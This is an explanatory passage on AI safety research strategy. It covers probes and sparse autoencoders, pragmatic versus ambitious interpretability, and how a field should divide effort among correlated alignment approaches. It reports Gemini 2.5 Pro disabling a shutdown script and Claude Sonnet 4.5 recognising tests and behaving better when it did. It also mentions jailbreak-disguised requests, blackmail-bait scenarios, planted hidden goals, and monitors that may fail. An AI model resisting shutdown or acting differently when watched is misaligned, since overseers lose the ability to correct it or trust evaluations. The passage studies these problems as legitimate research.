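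Like the chess ratings, the copying score would probably improve whether or not the approach was sound. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone gives sparse autoencoders a 50% chance of becoming a major tool. If they will become one, researchers have a 90% chance of improving the copying score within a year. If they won't, the chance is still 85%, because good engineers can usually improve a score. Seeing the score improve should then raise that person's estimate only from 50% to 51%.

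*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) warns that an autoencoder's error in copying its input may be a poor guide to its success on useful tasks. It also describes how easily such tasks can mislead researchers. Autoencoders repeatedly looked promising at first, but their advantage vanished each time the researchers tried hard to find a strong simple method to compare them with.

### Tests against simple methods

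In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing their autoencoders on a task that people outside interpretability would care about. They tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the detector's training data.

The simple method was a *linear probe*. It multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results. The team expected a detector built from one or a few readable features to do better on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe can use any pattern in the training examples, including accidental ones, while a detector based on features for "danger" and "violence" should have fewer ways to go wrong.

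The team trained the detectors on about 4,000 requests. Some of the harmful ones came with *jailbreaks*, wording meant to trick a model into complying, such as an instruction to play a role. Other requests looked harmful but only asked the model to count the words in a nasty sentence. The final test used about 3,850 requests with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the sentence in capitals.

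The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, where 1 means it ranked every harmful request above every harmless one and 0.5 is no better than chance. Detectors based on a single feature couldn't fit the training examples well. Detectors using about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

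Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoders' copy of the activity instead of the original, its score fell by about 0.001 on the training requests and by about 0.05 on the unfamiliar ones. But Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether better autoencoders would solve the problem. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary of concepts wouldn't help much.

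The autoencoders did help in one way the team hadn't been testing. One of the features that best separated the two sets of training requests represented question marks, because all the questions were in the harmless set. The team removed this flaw and others like it before the final comparison. That also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned to detect question marks otherwise.

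Other groups reported similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors under difficult conditions, such as very few examples or many wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. Simple methods could also find flaws in datasets about as well as autoencoders could. The evidence on steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its internal activity, is disputed. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page from Stanford, mentions a paper in which simple methods beat autoencoders and a reply claiming that autoencoders can do better.

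| Task | How sparse autoencoders did |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful requests in new disguises | Worse than a linear probe |
| Classifying text with scarce or badly labelled data | No consistent advantage |
| Detecting deceptive behaviour | Worse than a linear probe |
| Removing knowledge from a model | Poor results |
| Steering a model's output | Disputed |
| Finding flaws in a dataset | Useful, but simple methods also work |
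| Discovering things inside a model that nobody was looking for | Useful |

The more confidently people expected these tests to succeed, the more the failures should count. Suppose a test has a 60% chance of favouring autoencoders if they will become a major tool and a 10% chance if they won't. One failure lowers a 50% chance that they will to 31%, and three independent failures lower it to 8%. But Smith and colleagues admitted that in hindsight they weren't sure even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. If the 60% should have been 30%, three independent failures lower the chance only to 32%. The tests may also have failed for a shared reason, which would make the three failures weaker evidence than three independent ones.

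Smith and colleagues decided to make autoencoders a lower priority, though they didn't call them useless. They thought the field's large effort on autoencoders had made most sense while people hoped the method would transform all of interpretability. With that hope fading, they in effect judged that the by-products alone, a tool for exploring models and cleaning up data, justified much less effort.

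### Proxy tasks

In December 2025 the team applied the same reasoning to complete reverse-engineering. It was disappointed by its own progress and that of others. Autoencoders still left large errors, and larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated, which made it hard to tell what the disabled part did. Models had also begun to reason at length and use tools, so there was much more behaviour to explain.

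Better models also let researchers study problems that had been hypothetical a few years before. Some models now showed signs of scheming, or behaved differently when they recognized a test.

The team now starts each project with a "North Star", a stepping stone towards AGI going well, such as stopping models from acting differently when people test them. Nobody can try this on future models, so the team looks for a *proxy task*, which it can measure today and which should indicate progress. Success on the task has to be something that would make the researchers believe they had got closer to the North Star. Small improvements in copying error don't meet that criterion. In a talk published as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said that objective tasks help researchers find true insights, but that a true insight may still be useless. The North Star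 is meant to guard against useless insights.

A proxy task can test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams tried to discover it. In other cases, researchers just predict something, for example that a certain change to the instructions will stop a model from deceiving its user.

Researchers may also explore without a task, but the team recommends setting a time limit in advance, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a task that would confirm what they found. If they can't find one, they should usually move on. This limit is for a project, and is much shorter than most funders would set for a programme. The team accepts that some fields need longer.

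It also recommends trying the simplest method first. When the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's models, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, they began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused by instructions to finish its maths problems and also to allow the shutdown. Once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so the team didn't have to look inside the network.

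The team thought one more researcher would usually do more good working on proxy tasks than on reverse-engineering, though it wasn't asking everyone to stop reverse-engineering. It wanted to judge ambitious work by what it made possible. It also warned that people can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. For example, a lie detector that flags a model only when it writes "I should lie now" may do very well on a test but miss any model that lies more carefully.

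### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, couldn't rule out that its low rate of deception was at least partly due to its awareness of being tested.

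Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model for awareness that it was being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training, and they became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The researchers then suppressed this awareness. One way to do this is to give a model two nearly identical prompts, one describing a scenario as real and the other as fiction, and record how its internal activity differs. Subtracting that difference while the model takes a test makes it less likely to treat the scenario as fake.

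When the model's awareness of being tested was partly suppressed, the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects on scenarios built to tempt the model and on longer automated audits. Transformer reports that suppression increased misaligned behaviour only in some cases, so the 8% shouldn't be read as the model's true rate. Suppression may also have directly caused some of the misaligned behaviour, if the internal activity it changed was related to misalignment as well as to tests. Google DeepMind thought this unlikely.

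Google DeepMind concluded that partial understanding can be enough. Its researchers had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model, but they found a problem that ordinary tests had missed. The most effective method used a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did no better despite all the work that had gone into them. Tim Hua, who worked on a similar project, wrote that Anthropic had steered its model with both autoencoder features and pairs of prompts, and that misaligned responses rose only sometimes. The features had also helped reveal that the model's awareness of being tested was growing, which is the kind of discovery Google DeepMind still recommends autoencoders for.

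In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 significantly more often mentioned being tested than earlier models did, and that its internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour were modest so far. Suppressing this awareness during a test reveals what the model might otherwise do, but doesn't stop the next model from learning to recognize tests. Anthropic later tried removing training data that encouraged such recognition in another model, which at least addresses a cause.

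### Whether the field has given up

In its announcement, the Google DeepMind team posed the question "Aren't you just giving up?" and answered that, strictly speaking, it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on its actual goal of making AGI go well. Complete reverse-engineering was a means to the team's main goal, but it is the goal itself for someone who wants to understand neural networks for their own sake.

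The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought the team's way of reasoning was itself a problem. He argued that asking how each project will have an impact within ten years steers people away from major discoveries, because nobody can foresee what those will lead to. Newton and Darwin couldn't have planned their work that way. He added that many AI safety researchers of his generation had stopped trying to solve alignment, and he worried that the next generation would give up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence without knowing what it was giving up. He later clarified that this stronger complaint was mainly about work meant to persuade politicians and company leaders, and that Google DeepMind's programme was more principled than that work.

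Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that such work could determine whether a catastrophe happens. To explain why he and Ngo might disagree, he agreed with Yudkowsky that ordinary improvements matter most when the chance of success is somewhere in the middle. If ten projects each multiply the odds of success by 1.15, together they raise a 50% chance to about 80%, but a 1% chance only to about 4%. People who think the situation is nearly hopeless therefore have more reason to look for a breakthrough.

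Shah was surprised to learn that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Ngo doubted whether incremental projects help at all. He thought they could easily do harm, and that relying on them meant relying on luck. In the example, if five of the ten projects multiplied the odds by 1.15 and the other five divided them by 1.15, the odds would end up unchanged. Shah agreed that any given project might backfire but expected the total effect to be clearly positive, and neither had data that could settle the question.

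The interpretability researcher David Bau defended curiosity with the history of the telescope. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles, which let people keep working as their eyesight failed. Galileo used Murano glass to build telescopes, which the Venetian senate valued for spotting distant ships. He also pointed one at the sky and found moons around Jupiter. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues that AI gives people a second example of intelligence, which they can take apart, and that they should use it to ask what thinking is.

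A reader pointed out that Galileo had long cared about whether the Earth moves and hoped the telescope would help answer the question. Bau agreed and added some of this background to his text. Galileo's example therefore supports exploring with an important question in mind, which is fairly close to what Google DeepMind recommends. A two-week limit wouldn't necessarily have stopped Galileo, since he could see Jupiter's moons change position from one night to the next, but it would be a much greater obstacle to work like Darwin's.

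Google DeepMind conceded that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and that some researchers should do it. But it argued that researchers tend to do too much of this work because they enjoy it.

### When the score replaces the understanding

Another critic thought the new approach combined the disadvantages of two older ones, because it takes the extra work of looking inside a model and also has to compete on proxy tasks with methods that don't require that work. If researchers continue only the work that performs best on those tasks, they may stop learning how models think. The critic's example was a tool that uses one language model to describe another's internal activity in words. Its developers acknowledged that it might describe things that weren't there, and that nobody could trace parts of a description back to the activity that led to them. Such a tool might do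 well on a task without helping anyone understand the model better.

Proxy tasks that test understanding directly are a partial answer. In one such task, researchers plant a hidden goal in a model, so they know whether the teams looking for it have found it. But even there, a simple method may be enough. The teams had access to the model's training data, and some of their solutions amounted to a clever search through it. Google DeepMind acknowledged this and doubted that such a search would work on a model whose goals nobody had planted.

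It may matter when researchers introduce a measurable task. Google DeepMind said that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, starts with an interesting question and explores freely, then uses a measurable task mostly to check what it has found. A score can mislead researchers much less if they look at it only at the end. Google DeepMind thought this approach suited an unusually successful team better than it would suit most researchers.

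### The case for full understanding

Four days after the announcement, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defended the goal that Google DeepMind had dropped. Its author, Leo Gao, works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He compared partial methods to finding a bug by making a program print a few values at a time. Each test reveals very little, and the programmer can easily be misled. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that AGI will probably look very different from present models, and that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

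Gao agreed that researchers need feedback but said they can also get it without proxy tasks. His team looks for *circuits*, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they replace all activity outside it with average values and check whether the behaviour remains. A wrong explanation is unlikely to pass this test, so passing it is better evidence than a small improvement in copying error.

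In 2022 researchers explained one simple language skill with a circuit of more than two dozen *attention heads*, parts of a network that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but to do so it trained new networks with very few connections, whereas the 2022 researchers explained an existing model. Gao guessed that his team could extend the method to existing models. He hoped for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, as a step towards larger models.

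A critic replied that no person could keep all the detail of an AI system in mind, and that even one fully reliable answer about the system would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The critic saw little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one if Gao would accept good but imperfect answers. The critic still wanted people to pursue most of the same research, partly because it might carry over better to future systems.

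Another reader made a stronger case for Gao's side. Many practical methods find a sign of bad behaviour and then use it to improve the model, which may just teach the model to hide the sign. Full understanding would let developers find and fix the cause instead. In this reader's view, a research direction is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI, so a method that can do very little today could still deserve support.

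Gao conceded that full understanding might be impossible, and the results of 2026 show how far away it is. ARC still can't fully explain the AlgZoo networks it released in January, some of which have fewer than 1,500 adjustable numbers, while GPT-1 has about 117 million. The comparison is a little unfair to Gao, because his team designed its sparse networks to be easier to explain, but developers don't build their leading models that way.

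A developer that has to decide next month whether to release a model can't wait for any of this, and the work on Sonnet 4.5 is the better example for it. That doesn't settle what a researcher with ten years should do. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both sides from later that December, agrees with the pragmatic side that research has to be grounded in real behaviour and data, but argues that each side misses something. Gao's best evidence would be a circuit that let someone predict a failure in an ordinary model before any simpler method found it. Google DeepMind has said it would welcome a complicated method that passed such a test, so the two sides already agree on at least one result that would bring the team back.

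## Dividing a field among approaches that may fail together

A researcher with ten years to work may have to choose between Leo Gao's goal of fully understanding neural networks and Google DeepMind's proxy tasks. A field has enough researchers to pursue both, so it has to decide how many should work on each. The best division often includes approaches that nobody would choose if they were working alone.

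### Ten researchers and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or guess at the structure and build models. They agree that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building could have revealed the structure, so they have not found it.

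Suppose ten researchers can each choose between two methods. With n researchers working on it, the better method succeeds with probability 0.6n/(n + 2) and the worse one with probability 0.3n/(n + 2). These formulas are simpler than Kitcher's. The first researcher adds 20 percentage points to the better method's chance of success, and the tenth adds about one. Suppose also that the methods succeed or fail independently.

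| On the better method | On the worse method | Better method succeeds | Worse method succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 1 | 49% | 10% | 54.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 48% | 15% | 55.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 47% | 18% | 56.3% |
| 6 | 4 | 45% | 20% | 56.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 43% | 21% | 55.1% |

The best split is seven and three, but moving the first person brings most of the gain. After two or three have moved, the exact split makes little difference.

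Kitcher assumed, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods could never both succeed. Their chances of success would then add up, and the best split would be six and four, with a 65% chance of an answer. At the other extreme, if the worse method could succeed only when the better one did, it would add nothing, and all ten researchers should use the better method. So the value of dividing a field depends on how good each approach is and how their failures are related.

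Whether a field should divide also depends on how much extra researchers improve a method's chance of success. In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with n researchers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited researchers and k measures how quickly its chance approaches p as researchers are added. A field of N researchers should divide whenever ln(p₁/p₂) is less than kN, where p₁ is the value of p for the better method and p₂ is the value for the other. If p₁ is twice p₂ and there are ten researchers, the field should divide if k is above about 0.07. In another version, a method achieves little until it has a critical mass of researchers, just as half a uranium plant would have been no use to the Manhattan Project. A field too small to bring even one method to its full potential should put everyone on the better one.

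Kitcher points out that a lone researcher who cares only about reaching the truth would normally both believe and pursue the best-supported theory. Working on an inferior theory starts to make sense when other people are already working on the better one, so the difference between accepting an idea and pursuing it doesn't explain that choice by itself.

Kitcher thought real fields had benefited from such people. By the 1790s only a few chemists, including Joseph Priestley, still defended the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. In the 1920s and 1930s a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift although physicists had apparently shown that it required impossibly large forces. Du Toit turned out to be right and Priestley wrong, but Kitcher approved of both. His approval is consistent because a field has to decide how to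 divide its effort before it knows who is right.

### How prizes divide a field

Researchers who choose a method only by its chance of success will all choose the same one. Kitcher showed that ambition can produce a better result. Suppose whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If ten researchers all use the better method, each has a 5% chance of the prize. One who switches to the worse method alone has a 10% chance. Ignoring cases in which both methods succeed, researchers stop switching when they are split eight to two or seven to three, which is very close to the best division.

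This works because people on the same method compete for one prize. If everyone on a successful method received a full prize, all ten would go back to the better method.

Competition can also keep everyone in a large field on the same method. If the less promising method needs a critical mass of researchers, the first person to switch gains nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors could solve this by taking their students with them, which makes some local autocracy useful.

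Scientists compete to be first because whoever makes a discovery first gets most of the credit, and others get little, however close they were. Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this custom as a way to divide resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. He argues that it suits goals for which a second success adds little. Once one chemist has found the structure of a molecule, nobody gains much when another finds it too.

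Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this defence assumes findings can be replicated. If only the first team gets credit, nobody has much reason to check its work. The objection matters a great deal in AI safety, where a method that only seemed to work could persuade a developer to release a dangerous system. The second team to test such a method may do more good than the first.

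Prize-seekers also need to know roughly how promising each method is and how many people are using it. Kitcher thought scientists' ordinary sense that a method is overcrowded was a reasonable approximation. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticized both his model and Strevens's. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg instead pictures approaches as places in a landscape, where height represents how much each would achieve and scientists learn the heights only by exploring. That seems closer to AI alignment, where experienced people give the same plan anything from roughly a 0% to a 20% chance of success.

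### When everyone sees the same bad result

A field can divide its researchers well among several approaches and then converge on one too early. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example with four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works and wonder whether a new one is better. Their estimates of the chance that it is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two believe in it enough to try it. The new treatment is better, but both trials happen to come out slightly against it.

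If all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all go back to the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56% and she would have tried the new treatment again. Each trial had a 40% chance of misleading the researchers, so both would mislead them 16% of the time.

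Zollman then simulated small groups of researchers. In some groups everyone saw everyone's results, and in others the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. The rings found the better treatment more often but took longer.

Limited communication helped in Zollman's simulations, but his two treatments were extremely hard to tell apart, since the old one worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) repeated the simulations with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They found that limited communication helped only when the treatments were nearly equal, the researchers few and their studies small, and that otherwise it just slowed everyone down.

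The favourite historical example of harm from sharing results is also doubtful. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the kind that causes ulcers. On the usual account, his study persuaded doctors to abandon the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the responsible bacterium in the 1980s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the research literature of the decade before Palmer's study and found that doctors had already abandoned the idea. They think real examples of such harm may be hard to find.

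Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that extreme starting beliefs, like limited communication, keep several approaches alive, because a few bad results don't change researchers' minds. But if researchers with extreme beliefs also see few of one another's results, they never agree. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, groups did better when members copied any approach that was working better than their own, rather than always the best one. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that mechanisms that preserve variety can also slow a field's adoption of a theory that works.

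More simply, a funder can promise several approaches money for a fixed period and let everyone see all the results. This keeps one unlucky experiment from ending an approach. Zollman's findings therefore offer little support for keeping most results private, as MIRI did. Even in his sparsest networks, each researcher's results reached at least one other person.

### Questions far from existing knowledge

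Researchers may also stay too close to what they already know. Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, imagine all research questions arranged along a line. Neighbouring questions have similar answers, so each known answer helps people guess the answers to nearby questions. These guesses become less reliable with distance.

Suppose people can use such guesses up to one unit beyond the last known answer. In the model, discovering an answer 1 unit away then adds 0.83 in value, one 3 units away adds 1.5, and one 6 units away adds 1.15. The nearest discovery adds less than the one 3 units away because people could already guess much of what it reveals, and the farthest adds less because it leaves a gap in the middle where guesses are still poor.

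Someone who wants the greatest immediate benefit should therefore aim for the question at 3. But answering the question at 6 would help whoever comes next, because the question at 3 would then have a known answer on both sides. That would halve the uncertainty about it (its variance falls from 3 to 1.5) and make it easier to solve.

But the question at 6 is much harder to answer. Carnehl and Schneider conclude that a funder should encourage such a "moonshot" if society is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. Without encouragement, the researchers in their model choose questions too close to existing knowledge and fail too often. Alignment may not have time for that patience, because a discovery that would guide the next twenty years of research loses most of its value if the deadline is in five.

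### Approaches that share an assumption

The worked example with ten researchers treated the two methods as independent. Approaches in the same field often aren't independent, because the people who developed them read the same papers and rely on the same assumptions.

Suppose a field has five approaches, each with a 20% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Now suppose all five depend on the same assumption, which has a 40% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 50% chance of working, so each still has a 20% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is only 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 39%.

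| Five approaches, each 20% likely to work | At least one works |
|---|---|
| All need the same assumption | 39% |
| Three need one assumption and two need another, unrelated one | 54.5% |
| All are independent | 67% |
| Three need an assumption to be true and two need it to be false | 68% |

Two approaches that bet opposite ways on one assumption do slightly better here than five independent approaches, because at least some of the researchers must be right about the assumption. A portfolio should therefore be spread over different assumptions, and a funder who only counts teams will overestimate the portfolio's safety. Fifty drug candidates based on a single theory of a disease had the same weakness, since they could all fail if the theory was wrong.

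The difference is even clearer when the funder has money for one more team. If five approaches already share the 40% assumption, a sixth of the same kind raises the total chance of success by only 0.6 percentage points. An unrelated approach with a 5% chance of working raises it by about 3 points. Any unrelated approach with a chance above roughly 1% would be a better choice than the sixth, although a researcher comparing only their individual chances would prefer the sixth, at 20%.

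When approaches share an assumption, the failure of one also makes the others less likely to succeed. The first failure among the five lowers the chance for each of the rest from 20% to 12.5%, a second lowers it to 7% and a third to under 4%, whereas it would stay at 20% if the approaches were independent. If there is time to wait, a funder may therefore do better to try one or two approaches first than to start all five at once. Testing the assumption directly, where possible, is better still, for the reasons Steinhardt gave for checking a plan's weakest part early.

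Few grant applications list their assumptions, so a funder has to look for them. It can ask each team to describe a discovery that would make its work useless, then count how many teams describe the same one. Teams may not notice what they all take for granted, but someone from a rival approach is more likely to see it.

### Christiano's three kinds of alignment research

Christiano used this kind of reasoning to explain why he returned to ARC in 2026 to pursue a plan he expected to fail. He thought the large majority of current alignment research was of three kinds, and that all three might stop working before AI became broadly superhuman.

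Some researchers study *generalization*, which is how a model behaves in situations its training didn't cover. They want to learn how misalignment arises during training so that developers can make it less likely. Christiano calls these projects promising but highly correlated bets. Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of how developers arrange the details of training, in which case none of these projects would work.

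Others try to prevent harm from a model that is already misaligned by monitoring it, restricting it, or changing its training so that a takeover attempt wouldn't be rewarded. These methods stop working when people can't recognize a malicious action even after someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, but Christiano expects it to affect many of them at the same time.

The remaining researchers try to detect misalignment with tests or by looking inside models. Their work can persuade developers to act and give regulators something to rely on, but it doesn't repair the faults it finds. Developers would still have to slow down or turn to one of the other two kinds of work, which might offer no fix by then. Christiano thinks a four-year delay would be very hard to achieve, even with dramatic evidence of danger.

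Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down in this way. That number depends heavily on how correlated the failures are. If each of the three kinds of method had an independent 40% chance of breaking down, all three would break down only 6% of the time. To get 25% from independent failures, each kind would need a 63% chance. Christiano argues that failures are correlated within the first two kinds, and the third can't do much without them.

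His guess doesn't mean a quarter of the field should work on alternatives. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and so many teams already work on them that another would reduce that chance by only 0.1 percentage points. A first team on an unrelated approach that would work in 2% of the cases where existing methods break down would reduce the chance of failure by 0.5 points. The first few such teams are worth a lot, but later ones are worth less. Christiano thinks most alignment work should go into understanding how AI systems learn and behave, with a bit of effort on the best ideas for fundamentally new methods.

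One argument for waiting until current methods fail is that people will know more by then and AI systems will do much of the research. Christiano expects that period to be chaotic. People would be busy with immediate threats, and AI systems might still produce conceptual research that looks good but isn't. He also doubts that the failure of current methods would teach people much about how to replace them, since a future takeover attempt could be a more capable version of misbehaviour they have already seen. This is a good argument for starting early on problems that are already clear, but it depends on future systems resembling present ones. Christiano made such a forecast in 2016 and thinks it describes the AI of 2026 well.

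The main exception to his grouping is ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the kind Gao defends and Google DeepMind's team gave up. Christiano considers it quite similar to ARC's plan, so it adds less to a portfolio that already includes ARC, because both would fail if nobody could find good explanations of large trained networks.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In its 2023 statement on AI safety, Anthropic planned for a range of possibilities about how difficult the whole problem would be.

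| Scenario | How difficult safety is | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely sufficient | Preventing misuse and managing AI's effects on society |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough research can prevent it | Doing that research |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can reliably control AI systems more capable than people | Gathering evidence of this and warning against building them |

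Anthropic didn't know which scenario was right and wanted a range of research that would be useful across them. It also warned that a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until AI became very powerful. Good behaviour from present models is therefore weak evidence about which of the two is true, and much of the later debate among Anthropic's researchers has been about this evidence. Jan Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable, while Evan Hubinger thinks it may still be as hard as the Apollo programme. Both views fall within the intermediate scenario on the 2023 scale, and neither treats the problem as already solved or as hopeless.

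The scheme is useful because the same job can be valuable in one scenario and nearly worthless in another. Suppose one more research team would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point in the intermediate scenario, a team gathering evidence for a halt would lower it by 2 points in the pessimistic one, and neither would help in any other scenario. The research team is then the better choice if the intermediate scenario is more than twice as likely as the pessimistic one.

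A company that sells AI has a conflict of interest in doing the work that the pessimistic scenario calls for, because strong evidence would be a reason to stop developing its own products. Other funders should probably pay for some of that work instead of relying on Anthropic's portfolio.

### Wentworth's streetlight

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a harsher complaint in a postmortem of the field at the end of 2024. He compared alignment researchers to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, because he can see better there, instead of where he dropped them. In his view, most of them worked on easy problems and few on the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He blamed this partly on selection, because people who choose easy problems get results that win funding and attract newcomers, while those who attempt hard ones have little to show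 for years.

Kitcher's model helps to explain how this could happen even if everyone acts sensibly. A prize for solving the main problem spreads researchers across approaches. But a young researcher's next job usually depends on publications. If an easy project has an 80% chance of producing a paper this year and a hard one has a 10% chance, competition has to become very intense before anyone moves to the hard one. Rewarding publications therefore draws researchers towards the crowded approaches.

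One reply to Wentworth is that researchers who have no visible results can't tell whether they are getting closer to solving the problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted proxy tasks for this reason. A complete lack of visible results doesn't show that a problem is the important one, even though such results can mislead.

Rohin Shah's defence of incremental work is another reply. If alignment is only moderately hard, the problems that are easiest to work on may well be the ones that need solving. Wentworth's charge is most serious if alignment is very hard, so the disagreement is partly about which of Anthropic's scenarios to expect.

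Neither reply justifies putting nearly everyone in the same place. Even an optimist should want some people to work elsewhere, because the hundredth person working on the same easy problems adds little. Wentworth's preference has the same limit, since ten theorists who all assume that a mathematical theory of agents will apply to trained networks could fail together. The main consideration in placing the next person is whether their work would still be useful if the assumption behind the existing work turned out to be false.

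### Where the effort goes

Some researchers work on problems other than those that are easiest to study. *Theory*, one page of an online survey of AI safety research, lists nine theoretical agendas and the number of papers for each.

| Agenda | Papers | What it is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | Clarify and formalize notions such as agency and optimization |
| Behaviour alignment theory | 10 | Predict properties of future AI, such as power-seeking, with formal models |
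| Natural abstractions | 10 | Explain how systems learn concepts and when two systems' concepts can match |
| Other corrigibility | 9 | Find what stops AI systems from reliably accepting correction |
| High-actuation spaces | 7 | Infer a system's goals whatever it runs on |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | Define mathematically what it means for two agents to be aligned |
| Heuristic explanations | 5 | Explain networks automatically and predict extreme behaviour |
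| Tiling agents | 4 | Stop an aligned system from turning itself into an unaligned one |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 4 | Prove that a safety process works if it has enough resources |

The 65 papers are spread fairly evenly across agendas, and the three largest agendas each have only about 15% of the total. Five papers are on heuristic explanations, the kind of work ARC does. These counts are only a rough guide to effort, because a paper may take two weeks or two years, and many people may work on an agenda that produces few papers.

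The nine agendas are not nine independent bets. Agent foundations, tiling agents and the learning-theoretic agenda all start from mathematical theories of agents, and all would lose much of their value if such theories do not describe trained networks. The small agenda on high-actuation spaces, by contrast, guards against a shared failure. Its researchers suspect that later AI systems may run on something very different from today's hardware, such as chips modelled on the brain, in which case probes, steering and much of mechanistic interpretability might all stop working at once. Even someone who thinks this unlikely can see the value of having a few people prepare for it.

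Funders can correct the balance by describing problems they want solved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this through its Alignment Project, which supports alignment research. One of the project's research areas, *Learning Theory*, covers how training shapes what a model does in new situations. AISI organizes this area by the ways learning can fail. Under the first three headings (training dynamics, generalization, and oversight of systems that people can't easily judge), AISI lists 15 problems that researchers already work on and 11 for which it knows of no earlier work.

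A list of neglected questions gives newcomers alternatives to the crowded problems. But most of these 11 questions are about current training methods, so answering them would mainly strengthen the first of Christiano's three kinds of research and the oversight that supports the second. It would help less if those methods failed.

AISI is also unusually explicit about what some safety methods assume. In *debate*, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge a question too hard to judge alone. Some versions have a mathematical proof that the systems will answer honestly in all but a small fraction of cases. But these proofs apply only if training has come close enough to the equilibrium they describe. Even then, a single remaining error could be disastrous in a high-stakes setting. Two checks that each miss one dangerous action in 1,000 will both miss only one in a million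 if their failures are independent, but still one in 1,000 if they miss the same actions because both were trained on situations unlike the one the model is now in.

So a funder who supports three oversight methods may be relying on one assumption about how training turns out. AISI asks whether researchers can use learning theory to detect if a model has settled at a local minimum, a point where small changes no longer improve its score but it may still be far from the best solution. Work on that question could show whether the assumption holds, and might be worth more than a fourth oversight method that depends on it.

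## Goals that may be impossible or out of reach in time

A field can spread its researchers over many unrelated approaches and still fail if its goal is impossible or cannot be reached in time. Several authors claim to have proved that nobody can align or contain advanced AI. The way mathematicians responded to a similar proof about their own field in 1931 helps in judging these claims.

### Hilbert's programme

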